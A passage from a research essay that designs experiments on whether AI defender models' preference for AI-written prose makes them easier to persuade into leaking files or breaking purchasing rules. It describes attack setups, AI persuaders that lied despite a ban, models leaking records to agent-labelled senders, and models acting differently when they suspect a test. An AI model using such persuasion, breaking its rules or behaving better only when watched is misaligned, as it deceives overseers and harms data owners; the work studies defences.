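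Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) replied in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* that most of the disagreement came from which correlations each review had included. Oswald and colleagues had counted many that no theory expected to be positive, such as those between IAT scores and behavior toward White people alone. Under inclusion rules like those of the 2009 review, the newer data gave a correlation of 0.204 for race, close to the older figure of 0.236. Greenwald and colleagues also put the IAT's reliability at only 0.5 to 0.6 and advised against using it to identify individuals likely to discriminate. If the IAT's reliability were 0.55 and that of the behavior measure were 0.6 (an invented figure), then by the attenuation formula an observed correlation of 0.15 could reflect a true one of about 0.26.

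They argued that small effects still matter when they touch many people or affect the same person repeatedly. If one group has a 99 percent chance of a good outcome on each occasion and another has 98 percent, then after 25 occasions the share of people who have had only good outcomes differs by 17.4 percentage points. They also estimated, from New York data, that the racial gap in police stops would shrink by almost 10,000 stops a year if every officer scored one standard deviation below the average on the IAT instead of one above. This estimate assumes that the correlation between IAT scores and stops is causal.

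*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai et al., 2019) gives reason to doubt that step. It combined 492 studies and found that various procedures could shift implicit scores, usually slightly, but generally produced trivial changes in behavior. In the 63 studies with enough data, the change in scores did not explain the change in behavior. Most of the procedures were brief, and the researchers warn that measurement problems could have hidden a causal link. Still, the result suggests that training away defenders' preference for AI prose might not make them safer.

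The newest large study, *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), is an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a test together. It tested 2,114 White Americans and corrected for measurement error. Self-reports explained about 45 percent of the variation in discriminatory behavior, and indirect measures such as the IAT explained an additional 2.5 percent or so.

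The critical commentary *Willful Incompetence* (Replication Index, 2025) points out that the race IAT's uncorrected correlations with the four behavioral tasks were only 0.03 to 0.14. It also argues that two versions of the IAT give similar results partly because the tasks are similar, just as two thermometers left in the sun will show the same wrong temperature. Similarly, a test that asked defender models to choose between two messages might correlate with the kettle test only because both use forced choices.

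### Where the comparison with people fails

Random error is easier to reduce with models than with people, because an experimenter can run one model thousands of times from the same starting point, while a person tires and remembers the last test. Independent subjects are harder to find. Psychologists can recruit thousands of largely unrelated people, but there are only a few dozen models to test, and many of them are related.

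The kettle test also records an actual choice, whereas the IAT measures an association indirectly, through reaction times. That might make the kettle test a better predictor. In the closest evidence from language models, however, test scores predicted behavior poorly. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) tested models for sexism, racism and one part of morality. The scores were acceptably consistent, but their correlations with the models' behavior in related tasks were weak or negative. Psychologists designed those tests for people, so a test built for models could do better. The defender's explicit rule is a reason to expect weaker prediction, because it leaves less room for personal judgment than many of the human decisions in the IAT studies did.

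The argument that small effects add up may apply more strongly to AI than to people. Police officers vary, so a biased one affects only some drivers, but a company may run thousands of copies of the same defender with the same bias. If one-tenth of the bias carried over, AI prose would add about three releases per thousand requests in the example above. An attacker could also take wording that worked on one copy and try it on the others.

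## Experiments that would test the prediction

None of the studies described so far measured a model's preference for AI-written text and its vulnerability to hostile requests in the same experiment. Three experiments could do this. A factorial experiment, which varies several factors independently, would test the message-level and source-level predictions. Comparing many models would test the model-level prediction. A training experiment would change the preference and measure whether vulnerability changes with it.

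### A forbidden action that harms nobody

The defender needs a rule it can break without hurting anyone. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave models invented medical, financial, legal and company records containing unique marker strings. If a marker appeared in a model's reply, the model had leaked the record. A made-up payroll file with its own markers would work the same way.

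An experiment could also use a purchasing rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told twelve models, each acting as a company's purchasing chatbot, that the state required certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. The certified vendors charged nearly twice as much for the same toner cartridges. Buying from an uncertified vendor is harmless and easy to score.

The rule must also be hard enough to follow that some defenders break it, because a test in which every defender refuses provides little information. When the prompt stated the purchasing rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always followed it. When the prompt stated only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, models chose certified vendors between 19 and 100 percent of the time. That wording is too vague for this test because it omits what the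 regulation requires. Experimenters should instead keep the rule explicit and add pressure, such as a manager with a tight budget, until a defender breaks the rule about one time in five. They should also test the command without added pressure, since defenders in real use may fail far less often.

### Five things to vary

The factorial experiment would combine the following versions in every possible way, which gives 48 conditions.

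| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Writer of the message | A person, or a language model |
| Stated sender | "Dana, a person on the audit team", "Dana, an AI agent on the audit team", or just "Dana" |
| Channel | A direct message from a colleague, or text in a document the defender opens |
| Permission | A valid sign-off is on file, or there is none |
| Warning | None, or a notice that some recent requests were fraudulent |

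Dana has the same name and job in every version because Vijjini and colleagues found that a requester's rank affects compliance. The version with no description shows whether an AI label raises compliance or a human label lowers it. The warning should not mention people or AIs, because that would act as a second label. Some runs should contain no request, as a baseline.

El Yagoubi and colleagues have already run part of this experiment. They gave four older models the same privacy policy and records, and changed one sentence to describe the recipient as either a human user or an automated agent. In plain text, the models leaked data to human users 83.3 percent of the time and to agents 94.8 percent of the time. When the models had to reply in JSON, a structured format that software reads easily, the rates were 82.6 and 83.1 percent.

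This is some of the most direct evidence for the source-level prediction, but the agent's description also placed it in a technical workflow. When El Yagoubi and colleagues added a human software engineer in a similar workflow, GPT-4o leaked an average of 4.2 fields to the ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent was not statistically significant, so most of the effect may come from the technical setting. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap in the main test, 23 points, but showed no significant effect in the follow-up. The scenarios were deliberately adversarial, and in ordinary ones the leak rate was only 12 percent.

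*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) had people judge relationship advice, and varied the real author and the stated author separately. The researchers chose the texts that readers had rated most human, including those written by a language model. This makes false labels believable, but in a test of AI defenders it would remove the AI style being tested. The label shown to the defender should instead describe the message's sender. People send AI-written text, and AI agents forward text written by people, so every combination of sender and author is plausible.

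### Keeping the arguments the same

The human and AI messages must make the same arguments. One way to do this is to have a model rewrite a clerk's request without changing the facts, but models also make changes nobody asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when asked to change a text in some other way. The paper studied reward models, which score answers during training, and a corrected typo could raise a score by itself.

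Their solution is to rewrite twice. A model turns the clerk's request into AI style, then turns the result back into the clerk's style. The experimenters compare the two rewrites with each other and leave out the original:

style effect = average of [p(release | AI-style rewrite) − p(release | rewrite back into the clerk's style)]

A model has now rewritten both texts, so the effects of incidental changes should cancel out. This works if the model makes the same incidental changes in both directions, and if their effect adds to the effect of the style without altering it.

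The method may remove too much for this experiment, because tidy spelling could be part of what makes AI prose appealing, and it would cancel out along with everything else the two rewrites share. The experimenters should therefore also keep the clerk's original. Comparing it with the AI-style rewrite measures the full effect of having a model write the message, while comparing the two rewrites measures the part due to the requested style.

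Readers who don't know the study's purpose should check every pair for added claims, because a rewrite that inserts "as the manager confirmed" changes the argument. The experimenters should also match the messages' lengths. They should have a person and a model each write some requests from the same list of facts, so that the results don't depend entirely on rewriting.

### Measuring choice, belief and action

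The same defender should face three tests with the same messages.

To measure choice, the experimenters would show the defender two permitted requests with equal claims and ask which it would handle first. This is the kettle test with requests in place of products. Each pair should appear in both orders, and the experimenters should record the position of the chosen text in every trial, as Żatuchin recommends. They can then score each message by how often it is chosen and check whether the messages chosen more often also get the defender to release the file.

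To measure belief, the experimenters would ask the defender to estimate the chance that the sender has approval. They should ask in a copy of the conversation, so that answering cannot affect what the defender does in the original. They could ask again after some unrelated exchanges, as Jeong and colleagues did after eight exchanges. In that study, a Llama model's opinion changed most lastingly when the other side used no persuasion tactic, so the experiment needs a neutral message for comparison.

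To measure action, software would record whether the defender sent the file. Even automatic scoring needs checking. In Vaid's first experiment, readers who didn't know the experimental condition confirmed only 78 percent of the submissions that a program had flagged as cheating. After Vaid revised the program, the figure was above 99 percent.

The tools should behave like real ones. The file store should contain other files, searches should return sensible results, and the send tool should report success. Otherwise, a defender might refuse because the system looks broken.

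### Reading the results

Suppose the factorial experiment produced these invented release rates.

| Request | Human writing, human label | AI writing, human label | Human writing, AI label | AI writing, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, direct message | 2% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Forbidden, in a document | 1% | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Forbidden, direct message, with warning | 1% | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
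| Permitted, direct message | 90% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

AI writing multiplies the odds of release by about 1.5 in every row. Forbidden releases become more common, as the message-level prediction requires, but the odds of releasing permitted requests rise by the same factor, so there is no interaction between writer and permission. The defender is more likely to grant requests in general, but no worse at telling the two kinds apart. If the release rate for permitted requests had stayed at 90 percent, there would have been an interaction, showing that AI writing specifically weakened the rule.

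When a request arrives by direct message, the AI label doubles the odds of a forbidden release but has no effect on permitted requests. This interaction between label and permission supports the source-level prediction. The label has no effect when the message is in a document. This interaction between label and channel suggests that being an AI helps only a sender that already has some authority.

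The warning removes the label's effect but not the writing's, so only the label interacts with the warning. Writer and label don't interact with each other, because their effects multiply. A company with these results could warn its defenders about fraud to counter the label, but would need something else, such as rewriting incoming messages, to counter the effect of the writing.

### How many trials it takes

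Small differences between low rates take many trials to detect. For an 80 percent chance of telling a compliance rate of 2 percent from one of 3 percent, with the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, the number of trials in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

For comparison, Smith and colleagues ran 100 trials per arm for each pair of models in each scenario. They estimate that a single comparison could reliably detect only effects of at least roughly 13 to 25 percentage points.

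A factorial design is efficient because every trial informs both the comparison of writers and the comparison of labels. With two writers and two labels, 1,900 trials in each of the four combinations would put 3,800 in every arm of both comparisons. Detecting a one-point interaction between writer and label would take four times as many trials, about 30,000 in total.

Raising the starting failure rate would do more than any other change to make the effect easier to detect. An increase from 2 to 3 percent multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5. The same multiplier would raise a rate of 20 percent to 27.5 percent, a change that about 500 trials per arm would be enough to detect. This is the main reason to adjust the pressure until defenders fail sometimes. The calculation assumes that prose multiplies the odds equally at both rates. A smaller number of trials under the strict rule could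 check this assumption.

Repeated runs of one request give less information than the same number of runs on different requests. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, treating repeated samples as independent understates the uncertainty. In an invented example, if each arm had its own 190 requests, each run 20 times, with a correlation of 0.05 between runs of the same request, the 3,800 trials in each arm would give only about as much information as 1,950 independent trials. Using the same requests in both arms removes differences in difficulty between the arms, but AI prose may still help some requests more than others, so the experiment needs a wide variety of requests.

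### Persuaders that answer back

Fixed messages isolate the effect of the writing, but a real attacker adapts. When attackers can adapt, the AI and human attackers soon make different arguments, and any difference in their success could come from the arguments rather than the writing.

An experiment could separate composing a reply from wording it, so that the attack stays adaptive while chance decides the style and label. A persuader, human or AI, would write each reply after reading the defender's last one. A rewriting model would then put the reply into AI style or plain human style, chosen at random, and software would attach a random label. The rewriting model could weaken clever wording, so some runs should deliver the replies unchanged.

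Every arm of the experiment should have the same number of turns. In Smith and colleagues' reviewing tests, the approval rate was 18.9 percentage points higher on average with instructions to persuade, but the persuaders could keep trying after a rejection, while runs without such instructions ended at the reviewer's first decision. Part of the difference may come from those extra chances.

Another problem is that the persuaders lied, although this was forbidden. False claims appeared in 57 percent of the persuasion runs and 3.5 percent of the ordinary runs. The main analysis should keep every run in its assigned condition, because excluding the runs with lies would leave a sample that is no longer random. False claims should be reported separately.

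The experiments also need human persuaders. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders and GPT-5 tried to change the answers of people who knew them only as "an advisor". Participants who could not find a human partner within three minutes were paired with GPT-5, so assignment was not fully random. Using a model as the defender avoids this problem because it is always available. Human and AI persuaders should get the same instructions, practice time and access to the defender.

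### Defenders that suspect a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39 percent of the others. Suspicion did not necessarily cause this difference, because the more obviously dangerous episodes may have raised more suspicion. Suspicion can also lead a model to act unsafely. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behavior in a simulated test, but decided that the test probably required it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

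The worst case for this experiment is that the defender suspects a test more often in some arms than in others. If a message from "an AI agent" looks more like part of a test than one from a person, the defender may refuse it for that reason, and the experimenters would mistake the refusal for distrust of AI. They should compare suspicion across the arms but keep the suspicious runs, since the label may have caused the suspicion.

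*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures whether models recognize tests by looking for spontaneous mentions of a test and by asking models to tell tests from real use. Neither method is complete. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), knowledge about tests may make models safer even when they never mention it, although other studies found that adding or removing mentions of tests had little effect on models' answers.

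Realism is probably the best protection against test awareness. Okamoto and colleagues placed their chatbot in an ordinary workplace chat for this reason. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that simulated deployments brought GPT-5.2's rates of test awareness much closer to those in real use than traditional tests did. According to the UK study, some suspicion may be unavoidable when a task is so high-stakes that nobody would yet give it to a model. This is a reason to use mundane rules about toner and payroll files rather than rules about weapons.

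### A panel of many models

Every model in the panel would take the same choice test and face the same attacks from the same human and AI persuaders. Detecting a moderate correlation could take dozens of models, as calculated earlier.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable correlations can be when few models are tested. It compares four tests of agent safety, including AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and R-Judge, which measures whether a model recognizes unsafe behavior in records of other agents' work. Safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 with the ability to recognize harmless records on R-Judge across seven models, but 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven models gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

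The experiments should also measure vulnerability to more than one kind of attack, because a bias score that predicts one kind of vulnerability may not predict another. For example, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models on the AgentHarm test but among the three least robust to injected instructions on the InjecAgent test.

A defender shouldn't score well by refusing everything. On R-Judge, a program that always answers "unsafe" would get a better headline score than five of the 21 models. The panel should therefore include permitted requests, which would also measure general compliance.

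The choice test also needs a check for whether models choose by position. Buecheler and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B picked the first product about 97 percent of the time, so they didn't rank the model. The panel's plan should specify in advance how much position can influence a model's choices before its bias score is unusable.

To control for capability, the researchers can follow Wang and Han's method. They convert all the scores to ranks, remove the part of bias and of vulnerability that capability predicts, and correlate what remains. For ordinary correlations, this amounts to

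r_adjusted = (r_bv − r_bc × r_vc) / √((1 − r_bc²)(1 − r_vc²))

where b is bias, v is vulnerability and c is capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that more capable models have more bias (0.6) and less vulnerability (−0.4), and that bias and vulnerability have a correlation of only 0.1. The adjusted correlation is then (0.1 + 0.24) / 0.73, or about 0.46. Capability had hidden most of the relation. The same formula can also shrink a correlation, and a similar adjustment works for general compliance.

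The model-level prediction concerns each model's overall vulnerability, but the panel should also measure how much a model's vulnerability differs between AI and human adversaries.

Researchers should register their predictions publicly before collecting data. Wang and Han's team wrote down its plans before each stage, but the notes had no independent time stamps, and the team planned later stages after seeing earlier results. It therefore calls all its analyses exploratory. Vaid went further and recorded a predicted range for each result before launch.

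Finally, the analysis should leave out all the models from several developers until the end, so that no closely related models help to fit the prediction. The bias score would then have to predict the held-out models' vulnerability better than capability and compliance alone. The gain may be small. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) added measured tendencies to capability scores for 12 models. On unfamiliar tasks, this raised a measure of accuracy by only 0.019, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction.

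The bias score should also be compared with a short direct test, such as 50 forbidden requests. Okamoto and colleagues found that the models followed the purchasing rule between 43.5 and 89.5 percent of the time. Standard benchmarks did not predict which models would do well, but a model's behavior on the rule itself predicted its behavior in later experiments. If a few direct requests predict vulnerability better than the bias score does, a company has no reason to use the bias score.

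### Training the bias up and down

To test whether the bias causes vulnerability, researchers could train three versions of the same model on pairs of product descriptions. One version would learn to prefer the AI-written description and another the human-written one. The third would be a control, trained on the same pairs with randomly chosen winners, because any further training might weaken refusals. None of the training examples would contain a request. Researchers should repeat this with several model families and several training runs per version, since a single run could be unusual by chance.

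The main outcome is the difference in the odds of release between AI-written and human-written forbidden requests. In the earlier example, half carry-over meant that AI prose doubled those odds. If training lowers the preference to 50 percent, meaning no preference, the doubling should disappear. A change in general refusal would instead affect both kinds of request.

*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with trust in users. The researchers collected 2,000 conversations, each with two helpful replies, only one of which relied on a claim the user had made. From these, they learned patterns of numbers that make a model more or less trusting when added to its internal activity. Adding such patterns is called steering. Reducing trust this way lowered harmful behavior in all six models they tested. In Qwen3.5-27B, the success rate of injected instructions fell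 from 33.6 to 7.1 percent.

This makes the training experiment look feasible, since a disposition learned from everyday conversations affected how agents responded to attacks. But trust in users is different from AI-AI bias, and when Lasnier and colleagues reduced trust only in the user's messages, injected instructions in tool outputs succeeded no less often. A bias trained on product descriptions might also affect only some channels, so the experiment should test several.

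Lasnier and colleagues' checks are also worth copying. They tested the models on harmless versions of the same tasks and on general ability, and most models lost little performance at half the strongest dose. They also steered the models along patterns that earlier research had linked to refusal and sycophancy, but this did not reproduce the effects.

The check on refusal needs a large sample, because a small test could miss a real change. If a model refuses 95 percent of plainly harmful requests, showing that training changed this by less than two percentage points would take about 2,000 requests per version. The trained models should also still prefer AI text when it is better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that three of four steering patterns reversed 97 percent of judges' biased choices, but some also reversed many legitimate ones.

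Raising the preference for AI-written text may be harder than lowering it. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), steering lowered some biases by up to 42 percentage points but raised them by at most 7. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) counts a pattern as causal only if it works in both directions. That is a good standard here too, provided that training moved the preference both ways. If training barely raised the preference, an unchanged release rate would be only weak evidence that the preference doesn't affect release.

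### What would count for and against each prediction

To refute a prediction, an experiment has to show that any effect is too small to matter. A reasonable limit is one-tenth carry-over, which multiplied the odds of release by 1.15 in the earlier example, although a company facing millions of attacks might choose a lower one. If there is no real effect and defenders comply 20 percent of the time, the experiment needs about 4,000 trials per arm to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a multiplier of 1.15. If they comply 2 percent of the time, it needs about 32,000.

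| Prediction | Supported if | Weakened if | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message-level | AI writing raises forbidden releases, and messages that win choices also win releases | AI writing helps, but the messages that win choices do no better than the others | Models clearly prefer the AI messages, but the data rule out a multiplier of 1.15 |
| Source-level | An AI label raises forbidden releases when job, rank and channel stay the same | The label works in only one channel, or a human in a technical job does as well | The data rule out a multiplier of 1.15, or the human label does better |
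| Model-level | Bias improves predictions for held-out developers | The correlation depends on one developer, or disappears after adjusting for capability and compliance | The data rule out a correlation above 0.2 |
| Bias causes vulnerability to AI prose | The gap between AI and human prose rises and falls with the bias | The gap follows the bias in only one direction | The bias changes greatly in both directions, but the data rule out a matching change in the gap |

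The model-level prediction will be the hardest to refute. Even if an experiment tested 72 unrelated models and found a correlation of zero, it would only just rule out a true correlation of 0.2.

The factorial experiment should come first, since it takes the fewest resources and needs only a few models. If all of them prefer AI-written text but are no more likely to grant a release when the request is written by AI, there is little reason to train models to have a stronger or weaker bias. The panel would still be worth running, because the bias could predict overall vulnerability if both have a common cause.
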